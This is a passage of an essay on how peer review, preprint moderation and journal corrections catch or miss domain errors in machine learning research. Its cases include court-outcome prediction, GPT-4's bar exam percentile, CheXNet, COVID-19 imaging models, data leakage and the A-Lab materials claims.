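These faults are easier to see in hindsight, and a reviewer who noticed one would still have had to persuade the area chair. An EEG specialist who objected to the sequential order in 2017 could have explained the problem but would have had no measurements to set against an apparent accuracy of 83%. Even after Li and colleagues supplied the measurements, the original team disputed most of their conclusions.

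Some errors cannot be detected just by reading the paper. Li and colleagues could trace the missing filter only because Spampinato and colleagues had published their data and code and answered questions by email.

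## Which legal errors have passed review?

The right answer to a legal question depends on where, when and for what purpose somebody asks it. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko et al., 2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, gives the example of a company that sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. An American federal court may need to know the company's "principal place of business" to decide whether it can hear a lawsuit between citizens of different states. The answer is California, because the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the phrase means the place where senior officers direct the company. Before that, some federal courts gave more weight to where a company did most of its business, so the answer could have been Texas. A court in another country might use a different test.

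A dataset that lists "California" as the answer is therefore correct only for one procedural question, in one court system, since 2010. Legal systems also differ in how much earlier cases count. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) points out that past judgments bind judges in countries that follow precedent but not in civil law countries. Competent lawyers who agree about all of this still reach different conclusions on some questions.

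### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) describes a program trained to tell from the text of a case whether the court had found a violation. The data were 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life, and the court had found a violation in half of them. The program counted short sequences of words and grouped related ones into topics. Its best version was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The news article *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016) announced the result.

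All the text came from the court's published judgments. Aletras and colleagues removed the section that announces the outcome so that the program could not read the verdict. But the most informative section, "the circumstances of the case", is the court's account of the facts, published with its decision. The people who draft it may already know which way the case is going and give more space to the facts that support the result. Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis paper, the account can reflect a judgement already made, which makes this a form of data leakage. The account also doesn't exist until the case is over, so nobody could use it to forecast the decision.

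Aletras and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the section a "(sometimes crude) proxy" for the applications and legal briefs, which they could not obtain. They defend it by arguing that the court usually relies on the findings of national courts, has to appear neutral, and describes facts that the parties rarely dispute. These are fair arguments against outright bias, but they do not rule out selective emphasis. The paper also does not test whether the program would work on applications or briefs.

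Aletras and colleagues suggest that such a program could help the court prioritise new applications. In 2015, the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and issued 891 judgments on the merits. The program learned only from cases that had passed the first stage of that selection, so its 79% accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform on new applications.

### A legal reviewer's objections

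The paper appeared in *PeerJ Computer Science*, a journal rather than a machine learning conference. The paper's published *Review History* shows that one of the two reviewers had a legal background and no training in computer science or quantitative methods.

This reviewer found the main problem in the first round. The study showed a link between the result and the facts as the judgment described them, not the facts available beforehand. The program therefore did not seem to offer "any capability for ex ante prediction", meaning prediction before the event. The reviewer also searched the court's database and found at least 8,000 violations and 900 non-violations under the article on fair trials. The study's selection method should therefore have produced about 1,800 cases, but it used only 80. The same counts imply that always answering "violation" would be right about 90% of the time on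 real judgments under that article. That figure is not directly comparable with the program's best result of 84%, which came from a balanced sample.

The technical reviewer considered the method correct and asked for an experiment that combined word sequences with topics. This combination raised the average accuracy from 78% for topics alone to 79%. Meanwhile, the other reviewer was questioning what the accuracy score measured.

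In response to the legal objections, the editor asked for major revisions, then two rounds of minor ones. Aletras and colleagues added their caveats about the court's account of the facts. In the third round, the legal reviewer was still correcting the paper's explanation of the rule that applicants must first try their national courts. The journal accepted the paper 135 days after submission, compared with the 92 days that ICML allowed for the whole process in 2026.

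The published title still begins with "Predicting", and the abstract still reports that the models "can predict the court's decisions with a strong accuracy" without mentioning that the court wrote the facts. A domain reviewer found the error and prompted changes to the body of the paper, but most people who heard about the 79% accuracy would never have read that part. Aletras and colleagues also included a researcher from a law school, so people with legal expertise took part in both writing and reviewing the paper.

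Reviewers could have found another fault without legal knowledge. The sections on the law predicted outcomes less well (62%) than the sections on the facts. Aletras and colleagues cautiously take this as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts rather than to legal rules. They say that 360 of the cases had no law section because the court had declared them inadmissible and so found no violation. But only 292 cases in their sample had no violation, so at least 68 cases with a violation must also have lacked the section. Perhaps the software that divided up the judgments failed to find it. A program cannot learn much from missing text, so the comparison is poor evidence about how judges think.

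### How many studies forecast anything

Later researchers gave the problem a clearer vocabulary. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that papers had all called prediction:

| Task | Text the program receives | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying outcomes | The judgment, including the verdict | Sorting a database of past cases |
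| Categorising judgments by outcome | The judgment without the verdict | Studying which facts or phrases accompany each outcome |
| Forecasting outcomes | Only documents written before the decision | Advising a client or prioritising cases |

Aletras and colleagues categorised judgments, and most of the field did the same or something easier. *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed papers that claimed to predict court decisions, 171 of them by the count in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). Only about 7%, or roughly a dozen, made genuine forecasts.

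The review covered papers from many kinds of venue, so the other 93% is not an error rate for machine learning conferences. Not all of those papers are worthless, because categorising judgments can be sound research if the researchers call it that and do not offer the program to lawyers as a forecasting tool. The legal error is the claim that the input resembles what a lawyer has before a hearing.

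Any reviewer could ask who wrote the input text and when, but a machine learning reviewer might not think to, because a section headed "the facts" looks like raw data. A reviewer needs some familiarity with courts to know that the same people write this section and the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls* concludes that useful work on legal applications needs both legal and AI expertise.

Authors often use judgments because courts publish them in large numbers, while briefs and applications are harder to get. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) think a lack of data probably explains why so few studies forecast decisions. Researchers who do collect documents from before the decision give their program less information and, like the second sepsis team, can expect a score that looks poor beside the published ones.

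### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored about 298, and most states that use the exam require 270 or less to pass.

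The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so somebody had to choose a group of people to compare GPT-4 with. The researchers who ran the test used a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. GPT-4 ranks much lower in other groups:

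| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, took the average for first-time candidates (287.6) from official data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On these assumptions, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270. GPT-4 scores higher than 62% of all first-time candidates, and therefore higher than (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45% of those who pass. The abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in Martínez's table for a score of 300, a small error that reviewers at a specialist journal missed.

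Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6% accuracy, close to the original 75.7%. The score on the written half is less certain because two members of the original team graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers from real candidates, without the official grading guidelines or the training that official graders receive.

The original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are mostly people who have failed before. The final version of the paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), lists Martínez's preprint in its references.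 Its main text gives the score of 297 but no percentile for the whole exam. The evidence that GPT-4 passed is much stronger than the evidence that it ranked in the top tenth, because 297 is 27 points above the passing score even in a state that requires 270.

No journal or conference had reviewed the 90th-percentile figure when it became famous. OpenAI published it on its website and in a technical report that did not explain how it had calculated the percentile. Katz and colleagues' paper was then a preprint and mentioned the figure only in a footnote. The reviewed version appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2024. Martínez's critique was also a preprint when the press reported it in May 2023. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* accepted it in January 2024 and published it in March. No machine learning conference approved the figure, so the episode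 is evidence about claims that skip review.

The case also shows that legal training does not guarantee a suitable comparison group. Katz and Bommarito are both law professors, and the American Bar Association's magazine, the *ABA Journal*, repeated their figure in "Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile". Catching the error required knowing who sits the exam in which month, which is a narrower subject than law.

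Even if the percentile were correct, it would be unclear whether the exam measures the ability to practise law, a question of construct validity that medical exams also raise. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

### Lawyers as authors of a benchmark

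Machine learning venues do publish some legal work by people who know the law, such as LegalBench, which appeared in the NeurIPS 2023 Datasets and Benchmarks track. In August 2022, Guha and colleagues invited legal professionals to submit tasks that were useful in practice or tested a skill that lawyers find interesting. They checked the submissions for legal correctness and made the contributors co-authors. The resulting benchmark has 162 tasks from 36 sources.

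The design avoids several of the errors above. Tasks about legal rules specify the jurisdiction. In one task, a model must find the outcome of a Canadian tax case in the text of the decision, and the paper describes this as reading a judgment rather than predicting one. For tasks that require an explanation, graders use a guide that lists the necessary inferences and common mistakes. They mark correctness separately from analysis, so an answer that repeats the rule and guesses the right result gets no credit for analysis.

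Guha and colleagues also describe LegalBench's limits. It includes only questions with an objectively correct answer, although much legal work involves questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree. It is in English and leans heavily towards American law. Contracts and corporate law account for 58 tasks each. If a paper cited a high LegalBench score as evidence that a model could advise tenants in Germany, it would be making a new domain claim that the benchmark does not support.

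The team checked the legal content before submitting the paper to NeurIPS, so LegalBench does not show that NeurIPS reviewers could have found a wrong answer among the tasks. Reviewers could assess the description of who had written the tasks and how the team had checked them without legal training. The check can also go out of date, because an answer that was right in 2023 becomes wrong if a court overrules the case or a legislature changes the statute behind it, and someone with legal knowledge has to notice.

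### Law reviews, ICAIL and JURIX

Legal application papers could go to legal venues instead, but many of the best-known American law journals do not use ordinary peer review. Law students choose and edit the articles. They also check the footnotes against the cited sources, which is more than most machine learning reviewers do, and could well catch a paper that relies on an overruled case. But few of the students have the training to notice that a test set leaks information or that a comparison group is skewed.

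Two conferences are closer to what an application paper needs because they bring together lawyers and computer scientists. They are ICAIL, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, and JURIX, a European conference on legal knowledge and information systems. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* serves the same community. Much of the criticism in this section came from that community. The journal published Martínez's paper and the distinction between the three prediction tasks, and the study of pending applications appeared at a workshop held alongside ICAIL.

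That is a good record of correcting errors after publication, but mixed venues have also accepted papers that use the same language. In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, which also worked from published judgments. Two years later, they explained in the same journal why this should not be called forecasting.

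A purely legal venue might make the opposite mistake. The legal reviewer at PeerJ thought the arguments of Aletras and colleagues would struggle to satisfy readers of a legal paper because they relied on crude proxies. But the same reviewer called the work "really creative and interesting" and approved it after three rounds of objections.

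## How are domain claims checked when a paper appears as a preprint?

Machine learning researchers often post a paper as a preprint, which makes it public before, or without, peer review. OpenAI similarly announced GPT-4's bar exam rank before any journal or conference had reviewed it. Journalists and other researchers can use a preprint's domain claims as soon as it is posted. At that point, the only outsiders certain to have looked at the paper are the people who screen submissions for the website that hosts it.

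### What arXiv's moderators look for

Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, a free server that also covers physics, mathematics and several other subjects. Volunteer moderators, who are experts in their subject categories, check that each paper is in the right category, is scholarly in form and would interest researchers. arXiv calls these "quick checks" in *Volunteer Moderators*. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. Moderators can turn away papers that lack original research or seriously misrepresent data, but arXiv states that moderation is not peer review.

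The sepsis paper with the antibiotic orders would easily pass moderation because it has a method, a test set and references. In a machine learning category, its moderator would probably be a computer scientist.

Newcomers to a category also need an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough, but now an established arXiv author in the same field has to vouch for them. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the new rule was meant to discourage unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv" (Library Learning Space, 2026). Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but arXiv does not expect them to verify the work.

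Endorsement depends on the author's standing in the category where the paper is posted, not in the field of application. A computer scientist who has already posted machine learning papers can post one about sepsis without a new endorsement, while an intensive-care physician posting in the machine learning category for the first time may need an endorsement from a machine learning researcher.

Other recent rules respond to a flood of papers, many of them written with AI. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. It has introduced or clarified three rules:

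- Since October 2025, review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, as it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025).
- Authors risk a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier (2026) reports that some must then submit peer-reviewed work before they regain normal access.
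- Since October 2026, each author may make at most two new submissions a month. October's total still rose to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

These rules may give moderators more time, but a careful team that cites real references and submits one paper a month can still post a wrong clinical claim. The first rule could also delay criticism from domain experts. For example, a physician's position paper arguing against medical exam benchmarks now has to pass peer review before it can appear in arXiv's computer science section, but a research paper that relies on those benchmarks does not.

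### medRxiv's clinicians

The sepsis team could instead use medRxiv, a preprint server for health research founded by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Yale University and the medical publisher BMJ. medRxiv (2022) describes two rounds of screening, which typically take two to four days. In the first, staff check for ethical approval and clinical trial registration, and look for details that could identify patients. In the second, a volunteer clinician or other health professional considers whether the manuscript is health research and whether posting it could harm the public. Staff can refer doubtful cases to the server's founders or outside advisers.

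A clinician would therefore look at the sepsis paper, which might not happen at a machine learning conference. But the clinician would check for danger to the public, such as advice against vaccination, rather than for leakage. When the server opened, MDedge's *Preprints come to medicine* reported that screeners would not scrutinise study design or the strength of the science.

medRxiv does have a rule about the kind of conclusion a study can support. It advises authors to avoid causal language, particularly in studies of old records, and may decline papers that use it inappropriately. A screener might therefore object to the sentence "earlier alerts would save lives" but not to the antibiotic orders.

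medRxiv also warns readers that preprints "should not be relied on to guide clinical practice" and that news media should not report them as established information.

A clinical machine learning paper can often go to either arXiv or medRxiv. But medRxiv does not post manuscripts that are already on another server, so a paper that goes to arXiv first will not reach medRxiv's clinicians.

### What conferences do with preprints

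NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names before or during review. It tells reviewers not to look for these preprints, although coming across one is not a conflict of interest. This instruction helps keep authors anonymous, but it also means reviewers are unlikely to see public criticism of the paper. If a physician had already objected online to the antibiotic orders, a reviewer who followed the instruction might never find out.

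Preprints also affect how reviewers judge other papers. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated anything that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous work, so a submission could not be rejected for comparing badly with it. Earlier papers counted as prior work, whether they were arXiv preprints or published papers. If the first sepsis team had posted its AUROC of 0.89 on arXiv in February, reviewers could have criticized the second team's 0.70 for being lower, even though nobody had reviewed the first team's result.

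### CheXNet and the radiologists

CheXNet, the detector that did best on collapsed lungs with a chest drain, is a good example of a clinical claim that spread as a preprint. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, reported that it exceeded the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia. They had trained it on ChestX-ray14 and compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, treating the majority vote of three radiologists as the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.828, and all four radiologists fell below its curve. (The figure in an early news report, AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?*, was 0.788.)

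Two days after the preprint appeared, Stanford University announced the result in an article headlined "Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists" (Kubota, 2017).

In a later version of *CheXNet* (2017), the team replaced this comparison with one based on the F1 score, without giving a reason. For two readers of the same X-rays,

F1 = 2B / (2B + D)

where B is the number of images that both readers mark as pneumonia and D is the number that only one of them marks. The team calculated each reader's F1 against each of the other four, counting CheXNet as a reader, and took the average. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the advantage could have been tiny. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

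The formula gives the same value whichever reader counts as correct, so the score measures agreement. Each radiologist's average includes three comparisons with colleagues and one with CheXNet, so the average agreement between radiologists must have been about (4 × 0.387 − 0.435) / 3 = 0.37. CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another, but this does not show that it was right more often. If each radiologist makes different mistakes, a reader who sides with the majority will tend to agree with each of them more than they agree among themselves, but can still miss every case that the majority misses.

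Radiologists objected as soon as Andrew Ng, one of CheXNet's developers, promoted the result on Twitter. According to Practical Patient Care, some pointed out that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a range of information, not just the X-ray. The magazine adds that Oakden-Rayner, who published an informal review the following January, did not blame the team for this confusion. Rajpurkar and colleagues had mostly used the word "detecting", while Stanford used "diagnosing" in its headline. They had also acknowledged that the radiologists in their study saw no patient histories or side views.

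Other objections concerned the labels. ChestX-ray14 treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as separate findings, but HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now* explains that pneumonia is a type of consolidation, which is a type of infiltration. A radiologist might not separate them. One of the preprint's examples of a correct detection also hinted at the problem with chest drains, because it shows a collapsed lung in a patient who already has a drain.

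In 2018, the team published a study of CheXNeXt, the network's successor, in a peer-reviewed medical journal. This time they compared the network with nine radiologists, and three specialists in chest imaging decided the correct answers. The radiologists did significantly better on three of the 14 conditions and the network on one. The other ten, including pneumonia, showed no significant difference, and the team said the network performed comparably to practising radiologists.

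The results for emphysema changed most. The preprint reported an AUROC of 0.937, measured against ChestX-ray14's own labels, which mostly marked air trapped under the skin. Against the specialists' answers, CheXNeXt scored 0.704 and the radiologists 0.911. The networks and test images differed, so 0.937 and 0.704 are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a large fall after replacing faulty labels. These changes may not be due to peer review, because the team had run a new and better experiment.

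### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025, Microsoft announced an AI system, MAI-DxO, that had diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as a group of physicians. In the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or program starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and names a disease. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of physicians who debate what to do next. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians, and its tests cost about 20% less than theirs.

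The physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. These case reports are unusually hard, and a general physician with such a patient would normally look things up or call a specialist. The 20% is therefore weak evidence of how often these patients would get the right diagnosis in a hospital, which makes it an unsuitable comparator in the sense used for the sepsis paper.

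Microsoft openly described the restriction and defended it as a fair way to measure unaided human performance. The restriction also had a practical reason, since a physician with a search engine might have found the published case. But unaided performance is a poor guide to whether the system would help a hospital. A more useful test would let physicians use their normal aids on unpublished cases.

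The comparison has two other limits. Every patient had a serious disease, so the test could not measure whether the system would order needless tests for healthy people. Also, o3 alone was right in about 79% of cases, so the panel mainly saved money rather than improving accuracy. Any machine learning reviewer could notice the second limit, but judging how much the restriction lowered the physicians' score takes some medical experience.

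### How much papers change before publication

Most studies that compare preprints with their published versions concern biomedicine. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined preprints from medRxiv and bioRxiv in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed between preprint and publication in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes left the main message intact.

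In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020) used a checklist to compare how completely bioRxiv preprints and their published versions described methods and results. The published versions included about 5 percentage points more of the checklist items.

Small changes could mean that the preprints were already sound, or that journal reviewers missed the same errors as other readers. Neither study provides much evidence about preprints that no journal accepted, which may have been the worst ones. The results also may not carry over to machine learning conferences, because biomedical journals usually send papers to biomedical reviewers. The amount of rewriting is also a poor measure of what changed. Replacing "exceeding practicing radiologists" with "comparable to practicing radiologists"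 changes only a few words, but it makes a considerable difference to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

### The case for posting early

A conference would have given CheXNet three or four reviewers, perhaps none of them a radiologist. Because it was a preprint, any radiologist could read it, and several responded immediately. Preprints also speed up corrections. Martínez's critique of the bar exam percentile was public about ten months before a journal published it.

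Open criticism can also help papers that are sound. If a conference rejects the second sepsis team's paper, intensive-care specialists can still read the preprint and use its method.

The weakness is that critics choose what to read. CheXNet and GPT-4 attracted experts because they were famous, while an ordinary application paper competes with about 40,000 other arXiv submissions that month. Commenting on medRxiv is also uneven, and most preprints receive very few comments, according to Journal Metrics. In April 2026, medRxiv introduced a new commenting system that notifies authors of comments on their preprints. They can still ignore the comments, whereas authors who ignore a reviewer's objection risk rejection.

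## Do journals in the field of application catch and correct more?

The first sepsis team could send its paper to an intensive-care journal instead of a machine learning conference. Reviewers there would probably question the antibiotic orders, but they might not ask whether the team had tuned its network on the test set. If an error was published, the journal could print a critical letter, correct the paper or retract it.

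### COVID-19 models in journals and preprints

In 2020, hundreds of teams trained models to detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Some published in medical journals and others posted preprints, which allows a rough comparison of the two.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020. Of these, 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. The review judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The later journal version covers 62 studies and reaches the same conclusion, but IEEE Spectrum's *Machine Learning Faces a Reckoning in Health Research* reports that clinics were already using two of the models.

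In 16 of the 61 papers, the images of patients without COVID-19 came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. A radiologist who saw a few of the images would probably have noticed the problem, and so would a machine learning reviewer who looked up their source.

Other faults were harder to spot without clinical experience. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind, but X-ray very sick patients from the front because these patients cannot easily move. A model can therefore learn to recognise the direction of the X-ray instead of the disease.

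Some errors could have occurred in any field. Several public collections contained copies of one another's images, so teams could unknowingly test a model on images from its training data. One team reported testing on outside data, but that collection included both of the team's training sets.

Roberts and colleagues do not compare journals with preprints. However, they rate each paper's risk of bias in four areas (patients, inputs, outcomes and analysis), and their reference list shows where it appeared. Together these give the following results:

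| Where the paper appeared | Papers | High risk of bias in at least one area | Tested on data from a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology journals | 11 | 7 (64%) | 3 (27%) |
| Other journals | 18 | 16 (89%) | 5 (28%) |
| Preprints | 32 | 31 (97%) | 4 (13%) |

The preprints include four papers listed without a venue.

A gap in high-risk papers as large as the one between all journals and preprints would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20 (p is about 0.046 by Fisher's exact test). The gap between radiology journals and other journals could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.16). Both gaps are in the direction expected if radiologists catch errors that other reviewers miss. But stronger teams may also prefer radiology journals, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

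Even among the 11 papers in radiology journals, more than half had a high risk of bias, and eight had no test on data from a separate source. Derek Driggs, who co-wrote the review, told IEEE Spectrum that medical researchers expect such a test, whereas machine learning researchers commonly split a single dataset for training and testing. The radiology journals evidently did not require one. Roberts and colleagues also cite 12 papers in which patients and controls differed significantly in age or other characteristics. Six of these appeared in journals, including *Nature Medicine* and *Radiology*.

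Medical journals also accepted papers that left out basic information about the machine learning. Before their detailed review, Roberts and colleagues excluded 215 of 254 deep learning papers because their descriptions were incomplete. Of those, 61% did not properly explain how the team had chosen its final model, and 58% did not properly explain how it had prepared the images. Some came from *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, and Roberts and colleagues considered several of them otherwise high-quality. Incomplete descriptions can hide errors. Roberts and colleagues recommend that journals use both medical and machine learning reviewers.

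### Data leakage in 30 fields

Problems with machine learning methods are common well beyond medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had criticised work in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found data leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types:

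| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports accuracy on its training data |
| Preparing training and test data together | A program fills in missing values using both sets |
| Choosing inputs with the help of the test data | A team keeps the measurements that work best on the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
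| Temporal leakage | A model trains on data from after the period it has to predict |
| Dependent samples | Both sets contain images of the same patient |
| Unrepresentative test set | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases |

Machine learning reviewers know to look for the first four types, but deciding which inputs are legitimate takes domain knowledge and varies from problem to problem. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore do not divide illegitimate inputs, such as the antibiotic orders, any further.

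The last type also depends on the paper's claim. Leaving out borderline cases makes an autism test look better than it is, because those cases are often the hardest to diagnose. But the second sepsis team's exclusions made its test more representative, so a blanket rule against exclusions would penalise a sound paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of reviews that found leakage, published on their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The May 2024 version lists 41 reviews, which found leakage in 648 papers from 30 fields. Of these papers, 156 claimed to predict court decisions. Twenty of the reviews state how many papers they examined, and those twenty found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%).

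That is not an error rate for science as a whole, since researchers are more likely to review a literature they already distrust. But most of the original reviewers read papers without checking the code, so they may have missed some cases. The list also includes fields within computer science, so training in the discipline evidently does not prevent such mistakes. In computer security, for example, one review found leakage or similar errors in 22 of 30 papers.

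Leakage can also go undetected in prestigious journals. A 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on predicting civil wars themselves. They found 12 papers that tested a model on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained errors, the same four that claimed complex machine learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four appeared in top-ten political science or international relations journals.

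In three of the four papers, the research teams mishandled missing values. One team filled them in using the training and test data together, and the other two incorrectly reused a dataset with values already filled in. The fourth team used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the other.

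Political science journals have the opposite problem from machine learning conferences. Their reviewers can judge whether poverty is a plausible cause of civil war, but may not think to ask how a program filled in the missing poverty figures. A machine learning reviewer would have been more likely to ask, but might not have found the answer either. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors just by reading the papers, so a reviewer would have needed the code.

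Nine of the 12 papers also did not indicate how uncertain their comparisons between models were. One had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its AUROC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

### New materials in *Nature*

Journals can also publish wrong domain claims by authors who know the field. In November 2023, *Nature* published a paper on the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The system identified each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays shows how the atoms are arranged. The paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

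Other chemists soon disputed this. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main critique. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The A-Lab's targets were ordered crystals, in which each position holds a particular element, whereas in a disordered crystal two or more elements share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the targets, and that earlier researchers had already reported most of the rest. They also questioned the reliability of the automated diffraction analysis (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

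In 2026, the original team responded with *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the system that predicted them, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the diffraction data inconclusive for four, so the corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 attempts.

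As Di Gianluca and colleagues point out, the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Leeman and colleagues regard a disordered version as a different material, so the correction does not settle the dispute. The 36 successes show that the laboratory could usually make something close to its target, which is a much weaker claim than that it discovered new materials.

Checking whether a compound is new is hard even for specialists. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out compounds known to have been reported, then tried to make 34 that databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three were new and formed a predicted ordered structure. A more thorough search later found earlier reports of three of the compounds the team had made. A chemist reviewing the A-Lab paper could have questioned the word "new" and the neglect of disorder, but testing all 41 claims would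 have taken far longer than an ordinary review.

### Corrections after publication

*Nature*'s correction came more than two years after the original paper, so journals can be slow. But the article now contains the revised text, and readers can consult an annotated copy that marks every change. *Nature* also had reviewers check the new analysis.

Machine learning conferences have no comparable process, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. The largest ones generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, no way to attach a correction, and no power to make its authors withdraw it. Critics can write a separate paper, as they did about the brain recordings, but the original team took until 2020 to concede that its 2017 result was inflated. Critics can also comment publicly on ICLR papers, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that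 few people see these comments and that they carry little weight. Their evidence is mostly individual cases, and they acknowledge that some of it comes from personal experience.

One of their cases involves both kinds of venue. A paper in *Nature* and two at NeurIPS claimed that neural networks trained to track their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and other researchers later argued that the patterns came from subtle design choices that contradicted what biologists know about the brain circuits involved. Neither *Nature*'s reviewers nor those at NeurIPS had prevented publication.

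### Invented references at NeurIPS

In January 2026, NeurIPS had to respond to an independent analysis that had found references to nonexistent works in at least 53 papers accepted for its 2025 conference, about 1% of the total. Anyone could verify these errors. Language models sometimes invent references when used to write or format a bibliography.

The NeurIPS board replied that such references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For instance, authors might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. The board said that determining what the findings implied would take much more effort, and it announced no corrections or retractions in that statement.

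Jessica's *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, criticised this response. Jessica argued that references are part of a paper's evidence, so conferences should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results. Jessica did not much mind whether NeurIPS let these particular authors correct their papers, but thought the board should have made clear that it would not tolerate invented references in future. arXiv is stricter and may suspend authors for invented references.

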